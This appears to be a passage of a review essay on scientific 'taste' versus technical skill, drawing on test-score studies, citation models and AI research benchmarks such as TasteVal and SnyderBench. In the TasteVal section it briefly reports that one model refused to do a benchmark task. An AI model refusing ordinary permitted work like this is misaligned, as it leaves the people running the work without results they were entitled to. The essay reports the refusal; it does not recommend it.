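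These findings conflict less with the 2001 figures than they seem to. If the true correlation were 0.11, a study of 280 students would fail to detect it slightly more than half the time at the usual significance threshold. Selective admissions make detection harder still, because there are no results for the low scorers who were rejected. If test scores and later output correlate at 0.3 among applicants, and a programme admits the top 10 per cent by test score alone, the correlation among admitted students will be only about 0.13.

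Tests predict more when they can separate people at the very top. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed American children who scored exceptionally well on the SAT, a college entrance test, by the age of 13. In 2008 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 of them, all in the top 1 per cent for their age. More than 25 years after the test, those with higher mathematics scores were more likely to have published a scientific paper or obtained a patent, even among people with the same level of degree.

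The project has also followed 677 precocious children for 35 years and 605 leading graduate students in science and technology for 25 years to see who became eminent. Both abilities and preferences helped distinguish the kinds of eminence they reached. But the project's definition of eminence covered senior executives, judges and journalists as well as professors at research universities, so the findings are about careers and bear only indirectly on research.

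Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule used a more precise measure of technical skill, scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where teenagers attempt six very hard problems worth 42 points in total. They traced 4,711 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematics papers later in life and 4.5 per cent more citations. Over ten points, that compounds to roughly 30 per cent more papers and 55 per cent more citations.

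Olympiad contestants don't choose their problems, and they know that each one has a solution. Yet the higher scorers went on to write more papers, with more citations per paper. This is evidence against the idea that the best solvers tend to work on unimportant questions. But the higher scorers may have executed their research better rather than chosen better problems, and counts of papers and citations don't show which.

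### What the tests leave unexplained

A correlation of 0.23 leaves about 95 per cent of the variation in citations unexplained. The remainder can't all be attributed to taste, because it also includes the effects of everything else that affects a career, such as supervisors, money, health, persistence, the publishing habits of a field and luck.

In Agarwal and Gaule's data, contestants from low-income countries later produced 34 per cent fewer papers and received 56 per cent fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same scores. Many contestants from low-income countries had less access to universities where they could become mathematicians, so the gap does not show that they had worse taste.

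The GRE also does not test some technical skills, such as keeping a cell culture alive or tracing a fault in a detector. It would predict a researcher's output poorly even if that output depended heavily on these skills and hardly at all on taste.

A strong correlation would be just as hard to interpret. If people develop taste by doing technical work, as Poincaré and Polanyi thought, then a test of technical skill will also pick up some of what taste contributes. In either case, we can't tell how much taste matters from how much a skill test explains, so we need a measure of taste itself.

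### Why elite groups seem full of technicians without taste

Many experienced scientists will still say they know brilliant technicians who have no idea what to work on, much as Hamming said of his colleagues at Bell Labs. A selection effect could produce that pattern, and a worked example shows how strong the effect can be.

Suppose that skill and taste are unrelated among applicants and that both are normally distributed. A laboratory measures them perfectly, adds the two scores and admits the top 10 per cent. Applicants get in if their scores, measured in standard deviations above the average, add up to at least 1.81. Someone with average skill needs a taste score of 1.81, but an outstanding technician with a skill score of 2.5 can get in with a taste score of −0.69, which is worse than that of about three-quarters of applicants.

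We can work out what this does to the correlation from two quantities, the sum of skill and taste and the difference between them. When skill and taste vary by the same amount,

correlation = (variance of the sum − variance of the difference) ÷ (variance of the sum + variance of the difference)

Variance measures how spread out a quantity is. If skill and taste are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, their sum and their difference both have a variance of 2, and the correlation between skill and taste is zero. The laboratory admits only people with very high sums, which shrinks the variance of the sum to about 17 per cent of its original value, or 0.34. It does not select on the difference, so that variance stays at 2. Among the people admitted, the correlation between skill and taste is therefore (0.34 − 2) ÷ (0.34 + 2), or about −0.71.

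Now suppose that skill and taste have a correlation of 0.5 among applicants. Before selection, their sum has a variance of 3 and their difference has a variance of 1. Selection reduces the variance of the sum to 0.51, so the correlation inside the laboratory becomes (0.51 − 1) ÷ (0.51 + 1), or about −0.33. The staff would see that their best technicians tended to have the worst taste, although among applicants, people with more skill tended to have better taste.

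Real laboratories measure both qualities imperfectly and are also influenced by things such as famous referees and confidence in interviews, which weakens the effect. The last column below shows the effect if half of the variation in the admission score comes from factors unrelated to skill or taste.

| Correlation among applicants | Among the top 10%, perfect measurement | Among the top 10%, half of the score unrelated |
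|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.71 | −0.26 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | +0.27 |
| 0.8 | +0.21 | +0.68 |

So skill and taste will not always trade off within an elite group. Whether they do depends on how strictly the group selects, and on what criteria. A programme that admitted people on test scores alone would weaken a positive correlation between the two without reversing it. But in every row of the table, selection makes even closely related abilities look less related, and most of the people scientists know well enough to judge are colleagues who passed some selection of this kind.

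Which correlation between technical skill and taste matters depends on the decision being made. A director choosing a project leader from current staff should look at the correlation within the laboratory. If it is −0.33, promoting the best technician is probably a poor choice, whatever the cause of the correlation. For hiring, the correlation among all applicants matters, and if it is 0.5, a technical test will tend to select people with better taste as well. To measure that correlation, the laboratory would also need to assess the taste of the applicants it rejected.

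## What do publication records reveal about choosing problems?

Publication databases record millions of real choices about what to work on, made by researchers who spent months or years on the work. But the databases rarely show what else those researchers could have worked on, and a paper's success also depends on how well they carried out the work. Most studies measure success by citations, which are at best an indirect sign that a choice was good.

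### Luck and lasting differences

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate luck from lasting differences between scientists. From 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals, they focused on 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and at least one every five years. They measured a paper's impact by counting its citations from other *Physical Review* papers in the ten years after publication.

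Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in their list of publications. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists published their most-cited paper in the first two decades of their career. But the timing looked the same when the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, so the timing depended on when people published most.

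This is surprising if researchers learn to choose better problems with experience, because their most cited papers should then come towards the end of their publication lists. Perhaps they do not learn much, or perhaps their judgement improves while something else gets worse, such as the time they have for research, and citations reflect only the combined result.

Chance alone could not explain the differences between people. If every paper's citations came from one big lottery, two physicists with the same number of papers would differ only by luck, and the real differences were too large and too consistent for that. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed that

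impact = Q × p, so log impact = log Q + log p

where Q is a number that belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career, and p is a new random draw for each paper. Everyone draws p from the same distribution. Over many papers the luck averages out, so Q can be estimated by averaging the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtracting the average of log p (0.92 in these data) and converting the result back from a logarithm.

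For example, suppose one physicist's three papers receive 5, 20 and 80 citations and another's receive 1, 4 and 16. On a log scale, the first physicist's papers average 20 citations and the second's average 4. Dividing these by about 2.5, the average of p on the same scale, gives a Q of about 8 for the first physicist and 1.6 for the second. Both had the same luck, with draws of p of roughly 0.6, 2.5 and 10. A real estimate would need far more than three papers.

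Three of the physicists had published about 100 papers each, and their Q values were 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. Under the model, a typical paper by the first would receive about 25 citations and one by the third about 4, though about one in 40 of the third physicist's papers would still reach 25. Luck affects a single paper's impact more than Q does, since log p had a variance of 0.93 across the sample and log Q only 0.21. Q therefore accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in log impact.

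Q was also stable over a career. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers. For 95 per cent of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. Ranking physicists by Q identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers.

### Why Q is not a measure of taste

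In the model, scientists pick their projects at random, and Q describes what they then make of them. Read literally, this means that nobody is better than anybody else at choosing projects, but citation counts cannot test that assumption. Suppose one chemist consistently picks projects with four times the usual potential and carries them out twice as effectively as usual, while another picks projects with twice the usual potential and carries them out four times as effectively. Both have a Q eight times the usual value, so their records look the same. The estimate of Q gives only the product of taste and skill, with no way to tell how much comes from each.

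Sinatra and colleagues found no correlation between Q and p. High-Q scientists could still be choosing better projects, because any steady advantage in choosing would already be part of Q.

Q would also include other steady advantages, such as a well-equipped laboratory, a famous university or good students. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, points out that papers usually reflect what a whole team can do, so studying individual researchers in isolation cannot fully explain their results. Q changed little when Sinatra and colleagues divided the credit among co-authors or left out individual collaborators, so one brilliant partner is unlikely to explain a high Q, but a good laboratory still could. They acknowledged that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected education or institution. In Northeastern University's *New study*, Sinatra said that Q is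 "not a measure of the quality of a scientist" and may reflect location and even gender.

Reputation alone might produce something like Q. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. Most new citations were copies of earlier ones, and a paper was more likely to have its citations copied if its author was already well cited. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers, which would happen about 0.2 per cent of the time by pure chance. Simkin also argued that Sinatra and colleagues had miscalculated the pure-luck model's predictions, which made it look worse than it was, although the model with Q still fitted better after the correction.

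The simulation shows that reputation could produce differences like these, but not that it did. Simkin's own figures suggest that citations also reflect something about the work. Winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are about 29 times as likely as mathematicians in general to appear on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists, although only 6 of the 22 winners are on it.

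Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tried to distinguish a lasting advantage from one success leading to the next. They studied programmers who publish software packages, and measured impact by how many other packages came to depend on theirs. A lasting advantage should make a programmer's projects similar in impact however far apart they are in the career. If success merely brings attention to the next project, the similarity should fade as the projects get further apart. They found both patterns, and the lasting part accounted for only about a fifth of the persistence in impact. The share may be different in science. Ibrahim and Zaki declined to call the lasting part ability, because programmers judge each other's code partly by who wrote it and where that person lives.

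*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) extends the Q model to other creative work and still treats the personal factor as fixed. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) allows that factor to rise for a period. According to Ibrahim and Zaki's summary of later research, people tend to explore before such a streak begins. They may search until they find an unusually rich problem and then work through it. If so, good taste would show up partly as a temporary burst of success, which a single career-long number would miss.

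### Safe and risky questions

Other studies look at both what scientists chose to work on and how successful they were. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) used about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts to build a network of chemicals, linking two chemicals whenever they appeared in the same article. They then classified each new article by what it added to the network. A "repeat" article studied only known links, a "new" article connected known chemicals in at least one new way, and a "jump" article introduced at least one new chemical.

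Scientists mostly stayed with what they knew. Between 1983 and 2008, 86 per cent of the links between chemicals in published articles were repeats, 12 per cent were new links between known chemicals, and under 2 per cent involved new chemicals. These proportions hardly changed, even though the ratio of untried to known links grew from 22 to 188. Most untried links are probably not worth studying, so scientists were not necessarily too cautious.

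Riskier projects received more citations on average, with 12.90 for jumps and 11.00 for new projects, compared with 8.38 for repeats. These averages leave out projects that never led to a publication. Foster and colleagues therefore calculated how often risky projects would need to succeed to match the expected citations of repeats. A jump breaks even at 65 per cent of a repeat's success rate (8.38 ÷ 12.90). If 80 per cent of repeats led to a publication, 52 per cent of jumps would have to. They thought jumps probably succeed less often than this, which would make repeats the better choice for a scientist's citation count.

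Some scientists still take the risk, perhaps hoping for more than a steady supply of citations. Foster and colleagues found that winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals more often than typical scientists did. A postdoctoral researcher who needs a job next year could therefore be right to choose a safe project that a professor who wants to transform the field should turn down, even if both judge its chances correctly.

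The categories describe how adventurous a choice was, but not whether it was a good one. A chemist could introduce many new compounds without any of them mattering. Making a new compound can also take technical skill, so the prize winners' preference for jumps may reflect skill as well as taste. And because the data leave out failed projects, we cannot tell whether prize winners were better at recognising which risky projects would succeed or just attempted more of them.

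### What happens when researchers change direction

In 2025 Ryan Hill and colleagues reported in *Nature* that papers tend to have less impact the further their authors move from their earlier work. They called this the pivot penalty. It may arise because researchers who move far choose their new problems badly, or because they choose well but do not know enough about the new field to do the work.

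Some evidence favours the second explanation. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) reports that papers have higher citation impact when their authors have worked extensively on the topic before, although the link with reaching the top tenth of papers was weaker. Hill and colleagues also found a penalty when outside events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, drew researchers into new areas. Few people would call COVID-19 a poor choice of topic in 2020, though many of the newcomers may have shown poor judgement by rushing to answer the same obvious questions.

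*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) describes a similar penalty for applicants to doctoral programmes who change discipline, even though they have had little time to build expertise or a reputation that they could lose by moving. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. The letter may have reassured the admissions committee, or the applicants may already have learned something about the field from the person who wrote it. Those who changed discipline and enrolled were also less likely to graduate, so the committees' doubts may have been partly justified.

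Part of the pivot penalty may come from how it was measured. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) questions the use of journals instead of fields to define a change of direction, and suggests that changes in what journal editors want could explain some of the result. Researchers may also be more likely to change direction when their existing work is going badly.

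Staying with the same approach can also have drawbacks. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examines scientists' careers during the rise of deep learning, the approach behind most modern AI. Scientists who kept to their previous approach received fewer citations than others who published on the same topic in the same year and venue. Their work may have been worse, or their colleagues may have lost interest in older methods.

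Poor choice and missing knowledge are also hard to separate because missing knowledge can cause poor choices. A physicist who moves into cell biology may spend two years on a question that biologists settled long ago. The choice was bad, but the physicist might choose well after a year of reading. To separate the two, researchers could have newcomers and specialists swap the problems they had chosen, then compare the results. If newcomers did badly even on the specialists' problems, their difficulty would lie at least partly in doing the work.

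### Who conceives the work and who performs it

Many scientific teams report that some members choose the problem and others do the technical work. Some journals require authors to state who conceived the study, who performed the experiments and who wrote the article. Larivière and colleagues (2016), in *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production*, analysed such statements from 87,002 articles. Senior authors were more likely to do the conceptual work and younger ones the technical work. Teams divided their work more in medicine than in mathematics or physics. This makes sense if, as Poincaré thought, mathematicians make many of their choices while working on a proof, since it is then hard to give the technical work to somebody else.

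In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used 89,575 statements from four journals to examine which activities the same authors tended to report together. The activities fell into three groups: leading (conceiving, designing, supervising, interpreting and writing), direct support (collecting, performing and analysing) and indirect support (such as commenting and discussing). On average, 38 per cent of a paper's authors had a leading role in *Nature* or *Science*, compared with 45 per cent in *PNAS* and 43 per cent in *PLOS ONE*.

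Authors in larger teams tend to perform fewer tasks each, according to *Co-contributorship Network and Division of Labor in Individual Scientific Collaborations* (2019). Xu and colleagues estimated roles for another 16 million papers from information such as authors' career age and previous publications. They calculated that the share of teams in which fewer than half the members lead rose from 50 per cent in 1950 to 70 per cent in 2015. However, about one in five of the people their method labelled as leaders had reported only support work.

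Authors may also exaggerate their part in the idea when they write contribution statements. *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) uses evidence that doesn't rely on their accounts. Many scientists write in LaTeX, a typesetting system in which people define their own shortcuts, and these can reveal who wrote which section of a paper. The files suggest that some authors concentrate on conceptual sections such as the introduction, and others on technical ones such as the methods. However, the person who writes the introduction did not necessarily think of the question.

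These studies show that one person can conceive a project and another can carry it out well enough to publish it in a leading journal. That is evidence that different people can supply the taste and the technical skill, but it does not show how much a team loses by dividing the work. Team members can talk every day, so a student who notices something odd can ask the professor about it. The student also makes many small choices that contribution statements don't record. If a project failed because the person at the bench missed a clue, there may be no paper and therefore no contribution statement.

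Many of the senior researchers who now conceive projects spent years performing experiments for somebody else. They may not need to do the technical work on their current project, but without that earlier experience they might never have learned to choose problems well. Seniority also brings authority over what the team works on, so leading a project is weak evidence of good taste.

Xu and colleagues did find signs that dividing the work has a drawback. When more of a team's members led, its papers were more novel and received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. Among teams of the same size, the same person's papers were more likely to change the direction of research when leadership was widely shared. This might mean that people doing the experiments contribute valuable ideas when they have a say in the project. But unusual projects may also need more people to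 help shape them, and Xu and colleagues said the causes remained unclear. *Not Just Large* (2026) adds that different definitions of leadership have led to opposite conclusions about whether hierarchy reduces innovation.

### Scoring ideas and execution separately

In *Merit or networks?*, Li (2026) scored the ideas behind 6,208 economics working papers separately from their execution. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, issued the papers between 2010 and 2015. Li trained a language model to predict how prestigious a journal would publish a paper, based on a short summary of its question and contribution. The model then scored each paper's summary without seeing who had written it. Li used separate criteria to score the full paper on execution, including its statistical methods, robustness and writing.

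The idea and execution scores were only modestly correlated (0.36). Of the papers with high idea scores but weak execution, 40 per cent never appeared in any journal Li tracked. Strong execution could make up for an ordinary idea. Among papers with low idea scores, 48 per cent of the well-executed ones reached a leading journal, compared with 12 per cent of the poorly executed ones.

The execution score predicted citations much better than the idea score did. With the other measures held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the execution score went with roughly 80 per cent more citations, compared with 13 per cent for the idea score. This seems to contradict Schulman's advice that choosing the right problem matters more than technical skill, but the comparison favours execution in several ways. The execution score drew on the full paper, while the idea score came from a short summary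 and was probably noisier. One of the execution criteria was the paper's contribution, which depends partly on the idea. And since the model learned what prestigious journals accept, it could give too low a score to a question that those journals tend to overlook.

The correlation also depends on which model rates the ideas. When Li had a general-purpose language model without the special training rate the same summaries, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.11 with execution. The trained model may have learned to recognise signs of good execution in the summaries, or the general-purpose model's ratings may have been too noisy to show a stronger link.

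Both models scored finished papers, so neither assessed the economists' original choice of problem. By the time someone writes a working paper, they know what they found and can present the question to suit the answer. An economist who began with a dull question and stumbled on a striking result would get credit for a good idea. A better test would score research plans before the work began and follow every project, including those that never became papers.

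## What happens when one agent chooses the experiments and another runs them?

One way to compare researchers' judgement before the results are known is to give them all the same problem and the same assistant. If the assistant does exactly what each researcher asks, any lasting difference in their results must come from what they asked for. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* uses this idea to test tactical taste in machine learning, meaning the design and interpretation of experiments.

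Jaffe and Sherburn take their broader definition of taste, which also covers choosing problems, from Yilin Huang, who argued in a 2026 position paper that tests of AI research ability should measure judgement separately. Most of these tests score only the finished work, so a low score could come from poor ideas or faulty code. Successes can be just as ambiguous. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents outperformed human researchers on an alignment problem, but the agents both proposed the ideas and ran the experiments. *TASTE*, by Baig and colleagues, isolates judgement but compares it with researchers' preferences, whereas TasteVal compares it with the results of the experiments.

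### The Researcher and the Coder

In TasteVal, the Researcher describes experiments in words and never writes or runs the code. The Coder, which is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, turns each description into a program, runs it and reports the results. People and AI models take the Researcher's role under the same rules, and the Coder is not told whether the Researcher is a person or a model.

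Several rules stop the Coder from contributing its own taste. It may not run extra variations, explain the results or suggest what to try next. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder has to send it back. One AI monitor checks the descriptions and another checks the reports. The Researcher can see each attempt's score on one set of data, but the final result comes from a separate set it never sees.

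Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that models cannot learn the answers in training, but they published a similar, unused task. In that task, the Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts new text. Every language counts equally, although the web text includes 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu.

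In a sample exchange, the Researcher first gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, with no filtering. The Zulu text then has to repeat between four and five times. A sensible next experiment might test whether that much repetition helps, or whether removing spam first would be better. Choosing between these two tests takes no programming, but does require some knowledge of how language models learn. TasteVal therefore removes coding skill from the comparison but keeps the technical knowledge that taste depends on.

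Each run allows 40 hours of computing on a single H100 graphics processor and 120 hours in total. A badly chosen experiment uses up some of the computing budget, while thinking does not. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, usually with six runs per task.

For comparison, 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford attempted the tasks. They were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field first, and were not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

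This makes the baseline harder to beat than a typical expert. Each task had three experts on average, and the best of three random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The models' main results average over all their runs, so they had no such advantage.

The choice of experts could matter a good deal. Jaffe and Sherburn report "a large variance in human performance" but do not give results for each expert. Their confidence intervals account for variation across tasks and model runs but hold the experts' results fixed, so they leave out some of the uncertainty about the human baseline. Because each expert made only one attempt, the best expert on a task may have had better taste than the others or just better luck.

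### Measuring taste in computing time

Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the other researcher needs to reach it

Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the time each run took to reach the weaker run's final score. If the best expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and a model reaches that score after 20 hours, the model's multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2, even if the model improves further in the remaining time. If the model finishes with the lower score after 40 hours and the expert reached that score in 10 hours, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25.

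The overall figure is a geometric mean, so a model that is four times as efficient as the expert on one task and a quarter as efficient on another scores 1. Jaffe and Sherburn first compare models far from the human level with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result into human units.

They also report how good the final result was, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's.

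| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30 and a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there were only eight tasks and results varied enormously between them. Opus 5.5 refused to do one task, but leaving it out for every model barely changed Opus 5.5's multiplier. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

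The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

These trends can differ so much because progress within a run usually slows down. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to a researcher's score. A model that is always 0.1 ahead of the expert will reach the expert's final score in half the time, which is a multiplier of 2. But if the expert's final score is 1, the model will finish only 10 per cent ahead. The multiplier matters more to a laboratory that is short of computing time, while the final score matters more to someone who has already paid for the full 40 hours and wants the best possible model.

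### How the researchers worked

Older models such as o1 often found one solution that worked and then spent most of their budget adjusting its settings. Newer models were more likely to keep improving. Forty-three per cent of Claude Fable 5.1's runs improved on their chosen solution's test score after 30 hours of computing, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5's.

Models did better when they thought for longer. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the middle one and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn also made it write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. It then often predicted results and listed the conditions for stopping an experiment early. This seemed to make it 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

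Predicting results is useful because a researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out does not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.608 on their scale, and randomness in training and scoring meant the lowest possible error was about 0.211. Models closed about half of the gap between those two figures. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test the experts' predictions, so these results do not explain why the best models used their computing time more efficiently.

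The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was just noise. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. It also seldom abandoned an idea partway through, and it tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

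Suppose a researcher tries five changes that make no difference, and scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of the five will look about 1.2 points better than the original. A researcher who accepts it will build on a change that didn't help. TasteVal may not penalise this mistake heavily, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the scoring to have little noise. It could do more damage in fields with less precise measurements.

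### Did separating the roles make any difference?

Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 do everything itself. Its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it got when it described experiments to a separate Coder. This supports functional separability, since passing the work to another agent did not noticeably hurt the results.

The test was too imprecise to rule out a substantial loss from dividing the work. The ratio between the two multipliers was 1.05, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so the division could have made Opus 4.8 nearly a third less efficient or two-thirds more efficient. A single agent cost about half as much, at $101 per run instead of $190. It also carried out about three times as many training runs but was slightly more likely to act on noise in the scores.

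Opus 4.8 was also working with a copy of itself, so the Coder probably understood the Researcher's descriptions much as the Researcher meant them. People with different training may lose more when they divide the work. TasteVal's Coder is allowed to describe what happened but not to interpret it, so on tasks where odd details matter more, the Researcher could miss clues like the director of the second invented chemistry institute.

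The experts asked for more information about the work than the models did. Both could ask another AI system, the Liaison, for factual updates on what the Coder was doing. All 24 experts used it, asking a median of 28 questions. The models asked questions in only 69 per cent of their runs, with a median of four in those runs. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test how well the experts would have done writing their own code. If handing over the coding hurts people's performance more than models', the comparison understates how good the experts are.

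### Taste and general capability

TasteVal's results suggest that the same models are good at both choosing experiments and running them, even if one agent can do the choosing while another does the running. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a measure of general ability. A single trend line accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the multipliers, measured on a logarithmic scale, and separate lines before and after GPT-5.2 accounted for 95 per cent.

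This is evidence against statistical separability among AI models, but it is weaker than it looks from the percentages. AI companies have been improving many abilities at once, so almost any two will rise together across models released over three years. Tactical taste and general capability could match closely over the whole period even if they were unrelated among models released in the same month. The index is also not a pure measure of technical skill, since some of its tests may reward good judgement.

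The result is even weaker evidence about people, because developers usually improve the training process in many ways before producing a new model, while a person who spends five years learning to code may neglect other abilities.

### Is it taste or metric optimisation?

TasteVal's tasks have a clear score that usually takes less than ten minutes to calculate. A Researcher can propose a change, see whether the score improves and try again. This arguably measures skill at optimising a metric, which is only a small part of taste. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, describe AI research and development as a much cleaner field than their own, political science. Jaffe and Sherburn themselves attribute most progress on the tasks to "shallow and moderate optimization".

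To test how much the models relied on the score, they removed it from altered versions of four tasks. The Researcher learned that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it, and had no data to check its work against. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, either drop could have been chance. The experts had not attempted these versions, so the models were compared with people who could see the score, and the figures understate how well the models would do on equal terms.

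Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets chosen as likely to resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 usually held out part of its training data, but results on that part often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing how to measure progress is an important research decision, and the standard version of TasteVal leaves little of it to the Researcher.

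Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models were inventing new methods. Another AI model classified 540 of the models' final solutions. "Tuned" solutions used an existing recipe with adjusted settings, while "composed" ones combined existing parts in a new way. "Modified" solutions changed the structure of at least one part, and "invented" ones contained a part that did not exist in the literature. None of the 540 solutions, and none of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, counted as invented.

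The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their final solutions, 20 per cent were tuned, 72 per cent were composed and 8 per cent were modified. The models' lack of invention is therefore no reason to think they had worse taste than the experts. Someone with 40 hours of computing and a fixed target may be wise to combine methods that are known to work. But we can learn little from TasteVal about who would do better when existing methods are not enough.

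More successful runs tended to do more than adjust an existing recipe. In runs with multipliers below 0.5, most solutions were tuned versions of an existing recipe, while above that most were composed by combining methods. So the Researchers still had to judge which methods would work well together, even though they could see from the score afterwards whether they had been right.

The results have other limits. Each task uses one processor, whereas leading laboratories run many large experiments in parallel. Jaffe and Sherburn may also have underestimated the models, because they made little effort to find the best instructions for them. Most importantly, TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem, so it doesn't test whether the Researcher can judge which problems are worth working on.

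### Good designs for less valuable questions

Hall and Myers built SnyderBench to test both the choice of a research question and the design of a study to answer it. They named it after Jim Snyder, a leading political economist who was one of Hall's advisers. They showed 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste, then asked each model 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. This produced more than 260 usable proposals.

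Doctoral candidates in American politics and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they judged which design would answer its question more convincingly. They also judged which study would teach us more about an important question or mechanism in American politics, assuming nobody knew the answers yet.

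The models' designs improved sharply. Graders preferred GPT-4's design to Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time, but almost every leading model released since January 2026 did better than his published work. Early models often just compared states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, though the two groups might differ in many other ways. Newer models looked for natural experiments, in which circumstances outside the researcher's control make similar groups differ in the thing being studied. For example, to study the effects of holding office, a researcher could compare candidates who barely won an election with candidates who barely lost.

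杨 (2026) reports in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, an article on the results for the Chinese news site DoNews, that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at design 93 per cent of the time. But its questions were less valuable than those of some less advanced models. No OpenAI model's questions beat Snyder's more than half the time, and Claude Fable 5.1 was the only Anthropic model whose questions clearly did.

The comparison on design probably favours the models. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and researchers have since developed better ways to separate cause from effect. Snyder also had to make his designs work, whereas nobody carried out the models' proposals, so a proposal could look convincing even if the necessary data did not exist. Si and colleagues found that scores for proposals often failed to match scores for the finished projects, which is another reason for caution.

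The comparison on questions probably favours Snyder. Hall and Myers chose his heavily cited papers, so the models' questions were judged against some of the most successful from a distinguished career. A model could lose most of these comparisons and still choose better questions than the average political scientist does. Snyder's questions may also have influenced what the graders consider important, even if they did not recognise his papers.

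### Two ways to explain the gap

Hall and Myers suggest two possible reasons why the models did so much better on designs than on questions. The models may not yet have learned what makes a question important, or there may be no objective fact about which political questions are better, and so nothing definite for the models to learn. The human graders did not consistently agree about the quality of the questions, which supports the second explanation.

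The models' low scores can be meaningful despite this lack of agreement. If every grader chose at random, each model should win about half of its comparisons. Suppose instead that graders choose independently and have a 40 per cent chance of preferring the model's question in any pair. Two graders will then agree 52 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6), barely more than if they chose at random. Yet across 260 comparisons, the overall preference for Snyder's questions would be clear.

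So the graders may have had a slight shared preference for Snyder's questions while disagreeing about almost every pair. Their judgments could then show a difference on average, but not which of two questions is better. Such disagreement would also make it hard for any model's questions to win 93 per cent of the time, however good they were.

Hall and Myers also suggest that we may value a research question partly because a person asked it. This cannot directly explain the low scores, because the graders did not know who wrote each proposal.

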